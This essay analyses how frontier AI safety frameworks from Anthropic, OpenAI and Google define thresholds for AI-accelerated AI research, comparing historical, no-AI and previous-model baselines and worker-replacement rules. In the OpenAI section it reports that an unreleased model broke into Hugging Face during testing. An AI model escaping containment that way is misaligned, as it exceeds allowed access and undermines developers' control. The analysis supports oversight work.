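# Fixed historical baselines and comparison with the previous model in thresholds for AI research acceleration

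## What an acceleration threshold measures, and against what

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks and adding protections as those risks grow. The first one appeared in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses risks from AI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

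Most frameworks use capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a model ability that would be dangerous without further protection, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), restricts what users can do with the model, or both. The dangers the frameworks most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. An acceleration threshold, which concerns the last of these, is a level of AI-driven speed-up in AI research at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or review.

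### Why faster research counts as a risk

Faster AI research is a concern because other dangerous capabilities may arrive before the protections against them, not because it is harmful in itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it watches AI research because its acceleration could make all the other listed threats develop very quickly. OpenAI similarly warns in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself, might emerge faster than the company's present oversight can find and reduce them.

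Suppose a company needs nine months to build and test its defences against the next level of biological capability, and expects a model to reach that level in twelve, leaving three months to spare. If capability research doubles its pace while defensive work continues at the same speed, the model reaches that level after six months, three months before the defences are ready. If AI sped up the defensive work just as much, the defences would again be ready first. Some AI effort does go into defensive work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the part that AI systems were driving. Those shares measure inputs, so they don't show how much faster the safety work went.

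Acceleration can also compound, because a model that takes over part of the research brings its successor forward, and the successor takes over more. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, adds the risk of theft, since whoever obtained a model of this kind could use it to develop stronger ones.

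### The parts of a threshold

An acceleration threshold has four parts: the quantity the developer measures, the baseline it compares the present with, the factor that counts as crossing the threshold, and the consequence of crossing it. Anthropic's rule, in short form, is "twice the baseline rate of progress". The quantity is the rate of progress, or how much AI capability improves per unit of time on a stated scale. The baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect, or has seen, without much help from AI. The acceleration factor is the current rate divided by the baseline rate, and the threshold is set at two. Anthropic also sets conditions on what caused the speed-up.

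If Anthropic crosses its threshold, it plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, systematically study how its models behave, and get outside review of its Risk Reports, the periodic public assessments that its policy requires. OpenAI would halt further development at its highest threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Google recommends a higher grade of protection for model weights. Two thresholds with the same acceleration factor can therefore require very different things of the company that crosses them, so the choice of baseline can matter much more for one than for the other.

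"Twice the rate" also requires a scale for measuring progress. One common scale is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If better methods reach the same result with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline period in which training compute and efficiency both triple, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Twice that rate means two periods' worth of progress in one. Because this growth compounds, effective compute would then grow 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

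Logarithms make the comparison exact. The acceleration factor is the logarithm of current growth divided by the logarithm of baseline growth over the same length of time:

acceleration factor = ln(current growth) ÷ ln(baseline growth)

With 81-fold growth against a ninefold baseline, this gives exactly 2. With 18-fold growth it gives about 1.3, so a company that doubled the multiplier instead of the rate would declare the threshold crossed far too early. Effective compute is a weak scale in one respect, because it measures what goes into a model and does not directly measure what the model can do. The alternative is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

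### Four possible baselines

The simplest baseline is a past rate of progress. The developer picks a period in its own or the industry's history and measures how much faster progress is now. OpenAI, for instance, uses 2024, and one way to reach its highest threshold is to advance from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took that year.

A developer can instead ask whether AI supplies the output of a defined human worker or team. OpenAI's lower threshold, for example, is met when a model helps the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would. This baseline and the past rate are normally fixed, because the release of a new model does not change them.

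A previous-model comparison has a moving baseline, because the developer judges a new model by how far it exceeds the last model or models that it assessed. Google makes such a comparison when it updates a model that it has already examined in full. It need not repeat the full examination if the new version shows no material gain over the last version it fully examined. Each version that Google examines in full becomes the new reference.

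The remaining candidate is the no-AI baseline, which is the rate of progress observed or expected without significant AI contributions to AI research. The observed rate comes from past years when AI contributed little. The expected rate is an estimate, because a company that uses AI can't observe how fast it would have progressed without it. If a company believes that its staff would have made one year's worth of ordinary progress this year without AI, and they made two years' worth, its acceleration factor is two.

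### Capability, uplift and the rate of progress

Discussions of these rules often confuse three quantities. A model's capability is what it can do, for example the share of a set of programming problems it solves. Uplift is how much more researchers get done with AI than without it. The rate of progress is how quickly capability improves. A highly capable model gives no uplift if nobody uses it for research, and large uplift may raise the rate of progress only modestly, which is why Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling progress.

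In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the size of that last gap, using the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both numbers need some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the productivity figure also rests on informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had warned in a review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey that people find it difficult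 to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Even if the employees were exactly right, though, a twelvefold uplift would not produce twelvefold progress. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but the tests themselves run on computers, and a shortage of either input limits the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this with a formula that he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

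software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. If labour doubles and research compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If labour rises twelvefold, the factor is 12^0.55, or about 3.9.

Better software is also only part of effective compute. In Anthropic's example, half of baseline progress (in logarithms) came from efficiency and half from larger training runs. If the efficiency half goes 3.9 times as fast and the other half keeps its old pace, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (3.9 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 2.5. So a twelvefold uplift would put the company only a little above a threshold of two. The 2.5 is not a forecast, because the exponents are assumptions and the equal split comes from an illustration, but uplift will shrink in a similar way in any model where labour and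 compute limit each other.

Worker rules and rate rules can therefore give different answers on the same day. AI might give each researcher the equivalent of a good assistant while the rate of progress remains well short of double. The rate might also double before AI can replace the staff. In its criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR argued that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

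### Why so much depends on the baseline

Thresholds for biological weapons also have baselines, but theirs are easier to use. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Those tools don't change, and a tester can in principle make the comparison for one model at a time. Thresholds for AI research measure the developer's own work, and the developer uses each new model in that work. After a year or two, "normal" research at the company already includes a great deal of AI.

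Automation also happens by degrees. Anthropic tracks its own with a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that, by Anthropic's own measurement, the share of its AI research at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that Claude had not become fully autonomous in any measured area. A company that reported acceleration only once one model had taken over the research would not have reported this increase.

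Published estimates of the acceleration factor also rose in steps. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model), about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 in METR's assessment. Each figure is roughly an eighth higher than the one before. No estimate appears to cross a threshold when compared with the previous one, but the last is close to double the historical rate. Some of the increase may come from better data, since Mowshowitz attributes the final step to the inclusion of unreleased models.

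A developer may therefore pass its threshold without noticing. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then.

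The acceleration factor also depends on how it is estimated. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. With a threshold of two, the choice of analysis can put Anthropic clearly below the threshold or clearly above it.

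The table shows the type of baseline used in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google's of April 2026. It doesn't list the previous model as a baseline because none of the three companies uses it to define its threshold. Anthropic and Google compare a model with the previous one to decide when a fresh analysis is needed.

| Developer | Baseline for the rate of progress | Baseline for research output |
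|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No-AI baseline | Human worker |
| OpenAI | Past rate | Human worker |
| Google DeepMind | Past rate | Human worker |

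## Thresholds tied to a past rate of progress

OpenAI and Google both compare the current rate of progress with a past rate. Anthropic also used such a baseline from October 2024 until April 2026. Anthropic's version is the easiest to study because the company published the arithmetic.

### Anthropic's rule of October 2024

In the October 2024 edition of its policy, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in effective compute. Anthropic would count the threshold as met if, in one observed or projected year, the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it would in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It put that average at about 35x a year, so two years of growth would be 35 × 35 = 1,225x, which it rounded to about 1,000x.

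The 35x is itself a product of three yearly estimates:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training enhancements) ≈ 35

Post-training enhancements are improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and software that lets a model work as an agent. The figures for compute and algorithms come from Epoch AI's research, but Anthropic called its 3x figure for these enhancements an "informal estimate" and cited no measurement for it. The estimate may be accurate, but it makes up about 31% of the baseline on a logarithmic scale.

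Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly multiple, as in Anthropic's ninefold example, because two years of growth then happen in one. If effective compute grows 35x a year, doubling the rate raises that to 1,225x and shortens the doubling time from about ten weeks to about five.

Squaring also magnifies errors in the baseline. Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, which corresponds to yearly gains of between 6.3x and 1.8x. Replacing the 2.8x with either end of that range changes the baseline to 80x or 23x a year, and the threshold to about 6,400x or about 500x. The threshold is always an acceleration factor of two, but how much growth that represents is uncertain.

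The "twice the rate" rule also required AI-driven research to more than double the speed of software progress. If training compute had kept growing at 4.2x a year, software progress would have had to run at about 2.7 times its usual speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, for overall progress to double. Algorithms and post-training enhancements together normally contribute 2.8 × 3 = 8.4x a year, and they would have had to contribute nearly 300x.

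In October 2024 this rate rule shared a threshold with a rule about automating the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic needed at least enough security to stop thieves without state backing from stealing the model's weights, although it expected to need more. In March 2025 Anthropic separated the two rules and required at least protection against state-level attackers for dramatic acceleration. It did not change the period, the 35x or the 1,000x.

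### From effective compute to aggregate capabilities

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It would now act once it judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The company called this a "working operationalization", meaning a provisional way of applying a broader idea. The new definition of the threshold kept the historical period but dropped the yearly multiple and the reference to effective compute. The test was now a judgment about what a model could do, rather than observed or projected growth at the frontier. Outsiders had less to check because the policy gave no scale for "AI progress".

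The new wording was ambiguous as well. Anthropic described the threshold in general terms as AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A reader could reasonably conclude either that a model would cross it by making researchers twice as productive or that capabilities had to improve twice as fast. These readings differ greatly, because under the formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, with half of baseline progress coming from software, research labour would have to rise about sevenfold to double overall progress.

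Anthropic settled the question in April 2026 by requiring double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", meaning AI's abilities taken together, and not merely double the productivity of researchers. It also added the condition that the automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra compute or a general rise in productivity.

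The only figures in the April definition are illustrative, with a 9x baseline becoming 81x. They are much smaller than 35x and 1,000x, partly because the illustration has no term for post-training enhancements. Without that term, the baseline in the 2024 calculation falls to about 12x a year, and twice the rate gives about 140x. A company that tracked only compute and algorithms but kept the 1,000x threshold would reach it only when progress ran at about 2.8 times the old rate. A multiple should therefore be used only with the measure of progress from which it was calculated.

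In the same revision, Anthropic replaced the fixed period of 2018 to 2024 with the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. It reworded this comparison again in July. Anthropic described the April edits as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some changes to this threshold were substantive. The new baseline is surely one of them, because a historical average and an estimate of what would have happened without AI require different evidence.

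### OpenAI's one-fifth rule

OpenAI sets its highest threshold, Critical, at AI that can improve itself recursively through fully automated research. Either of two signs is enough. One is an AI agent that does research better than the best human scientists. The other is a model that causes a "generational model improvement" in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks. Four weeks at five times the 2024 pace would imply that an ordinary generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

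OpenAI calls the superhuman agent the leading indicator and the faster generations the lagging indicator. The second label is accurate because, if "several months" means six, the company would produce six or seven generations at the faster pace before it met the condition, and each could help build the next.

A larger problem is that OpenAI does not define a generation or explain how to decide that two advances are equivalent. One could compare o1 with o3 by benchmark scores, training compute or the time between releases, and get different answers. Release dates are especially poor evidence. A company can shorten the gap between models by shipping smaller updates more often, without making any more progress, or lengthen it by holding back a finished model. OpenAI could fix much of this by naming a capability index and stating how many points make a generation. Anthropic's 35x figure relied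 partly on a guess, but it gave critics a number to dispute.

The wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. The company had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI considers that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. These reasons concern cyberattacks and containment rather than research speed, so they give little indication of whether OpenAI will keep the one-fifth rule.

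### Google's "historical rates"

Google's acceleration level applies to a model that people have used to speed up AI development, so that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google used this wording in September 2025 and kept it in April 2026, in the fourth version of its framework. Neither version names the years that count as historical or gives a multiple for "substantially". Consistent with the text, one assessor could compare progress with the average rate since 2018 and look for a 50% increase, while another could compare it with the 2024 rate and look for a tripling.

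The rest of the wording is more exact. It requires that AI has already caused the acceleration, so a forecast would not be enough. Google says it may judge this using information about its own success in speeding up research, as well as tests of its models. That is sensible, since no benchmark can show by itself that development has become faster, but it leaves both the evidence and the standard with the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, makes this complaint about the whole framework, which it says still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

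Leaving the number out has some merit, because a company may later find that the period it committed to was unusual, and a precise multiple can give a false impression of precise measurement. But Anthropic dealt with that difficulty in 2024 by publishing a rough figure and showing how it had reached it, and Google could do the same.

### How much progress passes before each rule fires

How permissive each rule is depends on both the acceleration factor and how long the acceleration must last. OpenAI requires a factor of five and Anthropic required a factor of two, so OpenAI's rule appears far more permissive if only the factors are compared. Multiplying the factor by the duration gives the total progress, measured in months at the baseline rate. One year at twice the baseline rate gives 24 months of progress. Three months at five times the baseline rate gives 15 months, and six months gives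 30.

Critics of OpenAI's rule have claimed that it would take effect only after about three years' worth of progress. If progress suddenly jumps to five times the past rate and OpenAI waits six months, as they assume, the figure is two and a half years. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would act after less progress than Anthropic would have. The criticism looks overstated on these assumptions, but the sudden jump is the least realistic of them. If the rate rose gradually, more progress would accumulate before the rule took effect, and the criticism would no longer look overstated.

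Suppose instead that the acceleration factor starts at one and doubles every year. Total progress after *t* years is then:

progress in baseline years = (2^t − 1) ÷ ln(2)

The factor passes two after one year and five after about 2.3 years. The table compares this gradual rise with a sudden jump to the factor the rule requires. For Anthropic, the table shows the case in which the company waits for a full year of observed growth.

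| Rule | Progress before it fires, sudden jump | Progress before it fires, gradual rise | Calendar time, gradual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 2.0 baseline years | 2.6 baseline years | 1.5 years |
| OpenAI, "several months" = 3 | 1.25 baseline years | 7.1 baseline years | 2.6 years |
| OpenAI, "several months" = 6 | 2.5 baseline years | 8.8 baseline years | 2.8 years |
| Google | No stated factor | No stated factor | No stated factor |

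In the gradual case, three years is a large underestimate. Most of the difference between the two companies comes from the long period when the factor is between two and five. A lab whose progress settled at four times the 2024 rate would never trigger OpenAI's lagging indicator. Anthropic could have acted even earlier than the table shows, because its rule allowed projections. A correct forecast of the same trend would have met the threshold after about half a year.

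The comparison is approximate because the baselines differ. Anthropic's was a six-year average for the frontier of the whole industry, and OpenAI's is a single year, 2024. If progress in 2024 was, say, 1.5 times as fast as that average, every OpenAI figure in the table would be 1.5 times as large in Anthropic's years.

OpenAI's framework offers some answers to the objection that the threshold comes too late. The superhuman agent might appear before the faster generations do. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, which it ties to the help of a mid-career engineer. By then, the company expects to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical would require. And because reaching Critical would halt further development, a false alarm would be very disruptive. These points are fair, but they depend heavily on the other indicators. OpenAI gives no test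 for a superhuman research scientist, and such an agent would itself be a late sign.

The same critics argue, less convincingly, that a fivefold speed-up might be lost in measurement error. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency is about 3.2 times the lower end. If the baseline and the current rate both had independent errors of that size, a measured factor of five would be compatible with true values from about 2.2 to 11, and a measured factor of two with values from about 0.9 to 4.5. This is a rough calculation for one component of progress, and post-training gains are harder to measure. Still, a company could tell a fivefold speed-up from none, but might not be able to tell a doubling from none. The high factor gives OpenAI a clearer signal, but it allows a great deal of progress before the threshold is met.

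### Small steps, odd years and other causes

The main advantage of a past rate is that it stays fixed, so small increases add up. If progress is 20% faster at each of four successive reviews than at the one before, the acceleration factor reaches 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, and the developer crosses a threshold of two at the fourth review even though no single increase was large.

That protection ends if the developer changes the rule. Anthropic kept 2018 to 2024 as its period for less than eighteen months, and it dropped effective compute from the definition before that. A developer can also keep the dates but re-estimate the growth between them. Revising the yearly gain from algorithms from 2.8x to 4x would raise the baseline to 50x and the threshold to about 2,500x. Such a revision may be honest, but it would make the threshold harder to reach, and outsiders could see why only if the developer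 published a calculation like the one in Anthropic's footnote.

The choice of years is partly arbitrary too. A six-year average combines fast and slow periods and may describe none of them well. A single year is closer to present conditions but contains few observations. If a generation takes twenty weeks, only two or three fit into 2024, so one delayed release could noticeably change OpenAI's baseline.

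Anthropic's 2024 rule concerned AI's ability to cause acceleration, but its numerical test counted growth from any source. Hardware alone could hardly have met the test, since training compute would have had to grow about 150-fold in a year, but it could have contributed. Tenfold growth in training compute with ordinary software progress gives a speed-up factor of about 1.2, so a company might then need a smaller contribution from automation to reach two.

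Whether that is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. If the concern is that defences will fall behind, the cause of the acceleration doesn't matter, because a new data centre and an automated researcher can bring a dangerous capability forward by the same number of months. The cause does matter if the concern is a loop in which AI builds better AI, because automated research may speed up further as the models improve, whereas hiring and construction are limited by money and supply. Anthropic's condition of April 2026 reflects this second concern, as it refers to a trend that could lead to still greater acceleration.

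A total rate can also hide automation. Suppose AI doubles the speed of software progress while a chip shortage cuts the growth of training compute from 4.2x to 2x a year. On the 2024 scale, the acceleration factor would be about 1.4. The developer would be well below its threshold even though software progress, the part that feeds on itself, had doubled in speed. Reporting compute and software separately would avoid this mistake.

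### A limit on task length instead

A rate rule does not respond to steady growth, whichever baseline period it uses. At 35x a year, effective compute grows about 43,000-fold in three years, while the acceleration factor stays at one. Models could become very dangerous in that time without triggering the rule. Developers' separate thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks cover part of this gap, but they do not measure how much AI research the models can do.

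OpenAI's critics propose an absolute limit in place of the one-fifth rule. They would halt development when a model's time horizon, as defined by METR, passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Two months is roughly what a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. An independent body would make the measurement. The limit needs no reference period, and it guards against progress split into small steps at least as well as a fixed rate does, because it stays the same however many models it takes to reach it.

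Measuring a two-month time horizon would be difficult. METR said in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and two months is about 330 working hours, roughly twenty times as long. Timing one expert on each of fifty new two-month tasks would take a hundred months of work. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 330 in about a year and a half, which would leave little time to build the tests.

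Task length also measures capability, which only indirectly indicates the speed of research. A lab might double its rate of progress with models that handle thousands of one-day tasks and leave the longer planning to people. The two-month limit would then be reached only after the acceleration it was supposed to prevent. Or a model might exceed the limit on well-specified tasks but contribute much less to real projects, where goals are vague and experiments take weeks.

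Anthropic's policies of October 2024 and March 2025 treated a model as below the acceleration threshold if it could not carry out a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The company could rule out a crossing this way without estimating a rate, and a model that passed this checkpoint would prompt fuller tests. This seems a better use of a task-length limit than replacing the rate rule with it. A developer can use the limit to decide when to start measuring acceleration, and it is simple enough for an outside body to apply.

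## Thresholds tied to a human researcher's output

A limit on task length compares a model with a skilled person on one task at a time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also written thresholds that compare AI with a person's whole job or an entire research staff. Applying these thresholds doesn't require a scale for progress or a reference period of growth, but it does require a clear idea of what the human work consists of, and that work changes once AI takes over part of it.

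### Four reference workers

In October 2024 Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". "Remote-only" excludes work that needs a person in the room, and a model that did only nine-tenths of the job would not meet the requirement to "fully" automate it. A company with enough computing power could run ten thousand copies of such a model, but it could not quickly hire that many junior researchers. That may be why Anthropic thought even this entry-level ability could greatly increase the pace of AI development. Anthropic also expected to need a strong argument that such a model was not pursuing goals of its own.

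A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. The model has to add to what researchers can do, but it doesn't have to replace any of them. OpenAI treats this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate.

Google has an automation level as well as an acceleration level. A model reaches the automation level by fully automating the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean every team or at least one, and the threshold is much lower on the second reading. Google recommends stronger security for this level than for its acceleration level, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

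By July 2026 Anthropic had changed the comparison in its threshold from a junior researcher to all of its research scientists and research engineers. Its models would have to be able to substitute for all of them at no more than five times the cost. This threshold is far higher than the 2024 one because it includes the most senior people. The company relies on a separate test for a doubled rate of progress to detect acceleration before that point, and it concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

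| Rule | Reference worker | What AI must do | Cost limit | Date of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | One entry-level researcher | Replace fully | None stated | None |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer for each researcher | Help as much | None stated | 2024 |
| Google, automation level | Any team improving AI | Replace fully | About equal | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All research scientists and engineers | Replace fully | Five times | None |

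The cost limits matter because some researchers already use more AI than either limit would allow. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day, Anthropic's limit would allow $10,000 of AI a day for each person replaced, and Google's about $2,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. These figures don't measure the cost of replacing a researcher, since the agents work beside people who still have their jobs, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices.

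A cost limit also lets a model cross the threshold without becoming more capable. If the model can do the work at twenty times a researcher's salary, a large enough fall in the price of computing will bring it under the limit. This is reasonable up to a point, because cheap labour speeds up research more than expensive labour does. But a company in a hurry might pay twenty times a salary to finish a project sooner, and its research would then accelerate without the model crossing the threshold.

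### Tests measured in human hours

Developers cannot give a model a junior researcher's job for a year and wait for the result, so they collect tasks from the job, record how long skilled people took to do them, and check which ones the model completes. Anthropic used this method for its checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, contains a more recent example. OpenAI took 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which had cost experienced researchers between hours and days. Astra solved 78.05% of them, or 32. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement but placed it below its indicative threshold for High. The other tests asked models to

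- write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware,
- shorten the training of a small language model on a single chip,
- improve an existing open model within five hours, and
- solve 72 machine-learning competition problems.

OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach High. It also warned that the small training task could not show that a model can design and run training at frontier scale.

Such tests are better at showing that a model has not crossed a threshold than at showing that it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, acknowledges that a model can pass the tests without having reached the threshold. A researcher who fixes bugs also decides which experiments are worth running, which bug-fixing tests do not measure. But a model that fails at tasks lasting a few hours cannot do the whole job.

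The tests therefore lose most of their value when they saturate, meaning that models solve nearly everything in them. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had passed the threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below. Saturated tests cannot provide that evidence, so the company must strengthen its safeguards or find other evidence.

OpenAI has already had to change its tests. It dropped Monorepo-Bench because models were close to saturating it, and OPQA because some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Harder tests were necessary, but scores on the new set can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Outsiders can track progress toward a fixed baseline across such a change only if the developer runs both sets on at least one model.

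The time a task takes a human can also change. A bug that took an engineer two days in 2023 might take two hours in 2026, because the engineer now has an AI agent. If a developer re-times its tasks with staff who use current tools, a "two-day task" will be much harder than it used to be. OpenAI's description of its debugging test doesn't include the dates of the bugs or the tools the researchers had, and both matter for a rule with a 2024 baseline.

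### Asking the staff

Developers can also ask their researchers directly. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI polled 28 researchers, and 27 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. The question closely follows the High rule. It also clears up an ambiguity in the rule by giving the baseline researcher a 2024 model rather than no AI.

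A preference is weaker evidence than output. A model is available at any hour and needs no mentoring, so a researcher might prefer it to an engineer who would get more done. The poll also doesn't measure the size of the difference. Even so, a fair amount of bias would not reverse a result of 27 to 1.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. (In a separate question, it was 30% of the team's computing power.) If a team of ten is indifferent between having six people with agents and ten people without them, each person with agents is worth 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, people without. If an assistant engineer contributed as much as a researcher, giving one to everybody would double the team's labour, so 1.7 would fall short of the High level.

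The two results need not conflict, because people may be reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons other than their output, and an engineer may add less than a researcher does. For the High rule, the preference poll deserves more weight because its question closely matches the rule. But 1.7 is far below the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's employees reported in the autumn, which suggests that the form of the question strongly affects the answer.

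A dated baseline also creates a problem for surveys, because by late 2026 few researchers will have used a 2024 model recently, and those hired that year won't have worked at OpenAI in 2024. For better evidence, OpenAI could run a trial that gives some researchers an archived 2024 model and a human engineer for several weeks, gives others the newest model, and compares what they finish. The trial would be expensive, but the archived model would behave as it did in 2024.

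### When the job changes and the words do not

Anthropic's 2024 rule named a job title but gave no date. Once AI does the routine part of a junior researcher's work, the junior researcher spends the day on other tasks, such as directing agents and checking their results. An assessor who then asks whether AI could replace "an entry-level researcher" is asking about a different and probably harder job, done by someone who already works with AI, so the baseline has moved without any edit to the policy.

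The jobs of OpenAI's own researchers have changed in this way. Infobae reports that in October each of them ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Some complained that the agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that needed close review before anyone scaled it up. Reviewing the output of several agents at once is very unlikely to have been a large part of the job in 2024. People still came up with most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas, though for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

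The job used as the reference could also disappear. According to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, the senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, and human internships at the company are likely to be scarce. A company that stops hiring beginners will have no current beginners to compare its models with. If it hires only a few exceptional ones, the threshold becomes harder to meet.

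OpenAI's High rule avoids most of this by attaching a year to its baseline, so the assessor has to imagine the work and tools of 2024. But the middle tier for loss of control in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no date for its baseline. It describes a model whose impact is broadly equivalent to "an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks. An expert in 2028 will presumably have much better AI than an expert in 2026, so the tier may become harder to reach.

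### A job of ten tasks

Suppose an entry-level researcher in 2024 had ten tasks, each taking a tenth of the week. AI learns to do eight of them, and the researcher takes on eight new ones. Is AI now 80% of the way to meeting Anthropic's 2024 rule, or has it made no progress toward it?

The model has not met the rule as worded, because "fully" means all ten tasks. Calling the rule 80% met would also suggest that the model had made four-fifths of the necessary progress, which doesn't follow. The remaining two tasks may be the hardest, and AI might take a month or ten years to learn them.

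The effect on research could be large all the same. If the automated tasks take no human time and the researcher fills the freed hours with equally useful work, then:

output per researcher = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the job automated)

Automating eight of ten tasks raises output fivefold, or about 3.6-fold if checking the AI's work takes a tenth of the time those eight tasks used to take. If a whole staff had a fivefold gain, then by the formula Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, software progress would be about 2.4 times as fast. Overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast, assuming as before that software accounts for half of baseline progress. Research could therefore be most of the way to a doubled rate without meeting a full-replacement rule.

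On the same facts, a company could pass OpenAI's High threshold much earlier than Anthropic's 2024 threshold, which it would pass only when AI does all ten tasks. If an assistant is worth as much as a researcher, OpenAI's rule requires output to double, which happens when AI does five of the tasks.

The date of the job matters when people keep moving to new work. The table follows the same researcher through two rounds of automation.

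| Event | Share of the 2024 job automated | Share of the current job automated |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns eight of the ten tasks | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The researcher takes on eight new tasks | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AI learns six of the new tasks | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| The researcher takes on six more | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AI learns the last two tasks from 2024 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

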